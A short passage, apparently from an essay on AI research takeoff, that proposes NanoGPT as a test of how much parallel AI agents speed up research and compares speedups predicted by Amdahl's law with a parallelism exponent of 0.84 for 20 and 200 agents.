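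NanoGPT would be an easy test, since its training runs are short and a computer can score the results. A leading company's most important experiments may take weeks and a large share of its chips, so a team that scaled well on NanoGPT might scale much worse on the research that matters most for takeoff. Poor scaling even on NanoGPT would be strong evidence of a low limit on how much extra copies can speed up research.

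The closest published tests appear to be the coding experiments, but they used teams too small to reveal a ceiling and did not vary the chips available for experiments. For 20 agents, Amdahl's law and a constant λ of 0.84 predict similar speedups, of about 10 and 12. For 200 agents they predict 18 and 86, a difference that would be visible even in noisy results.
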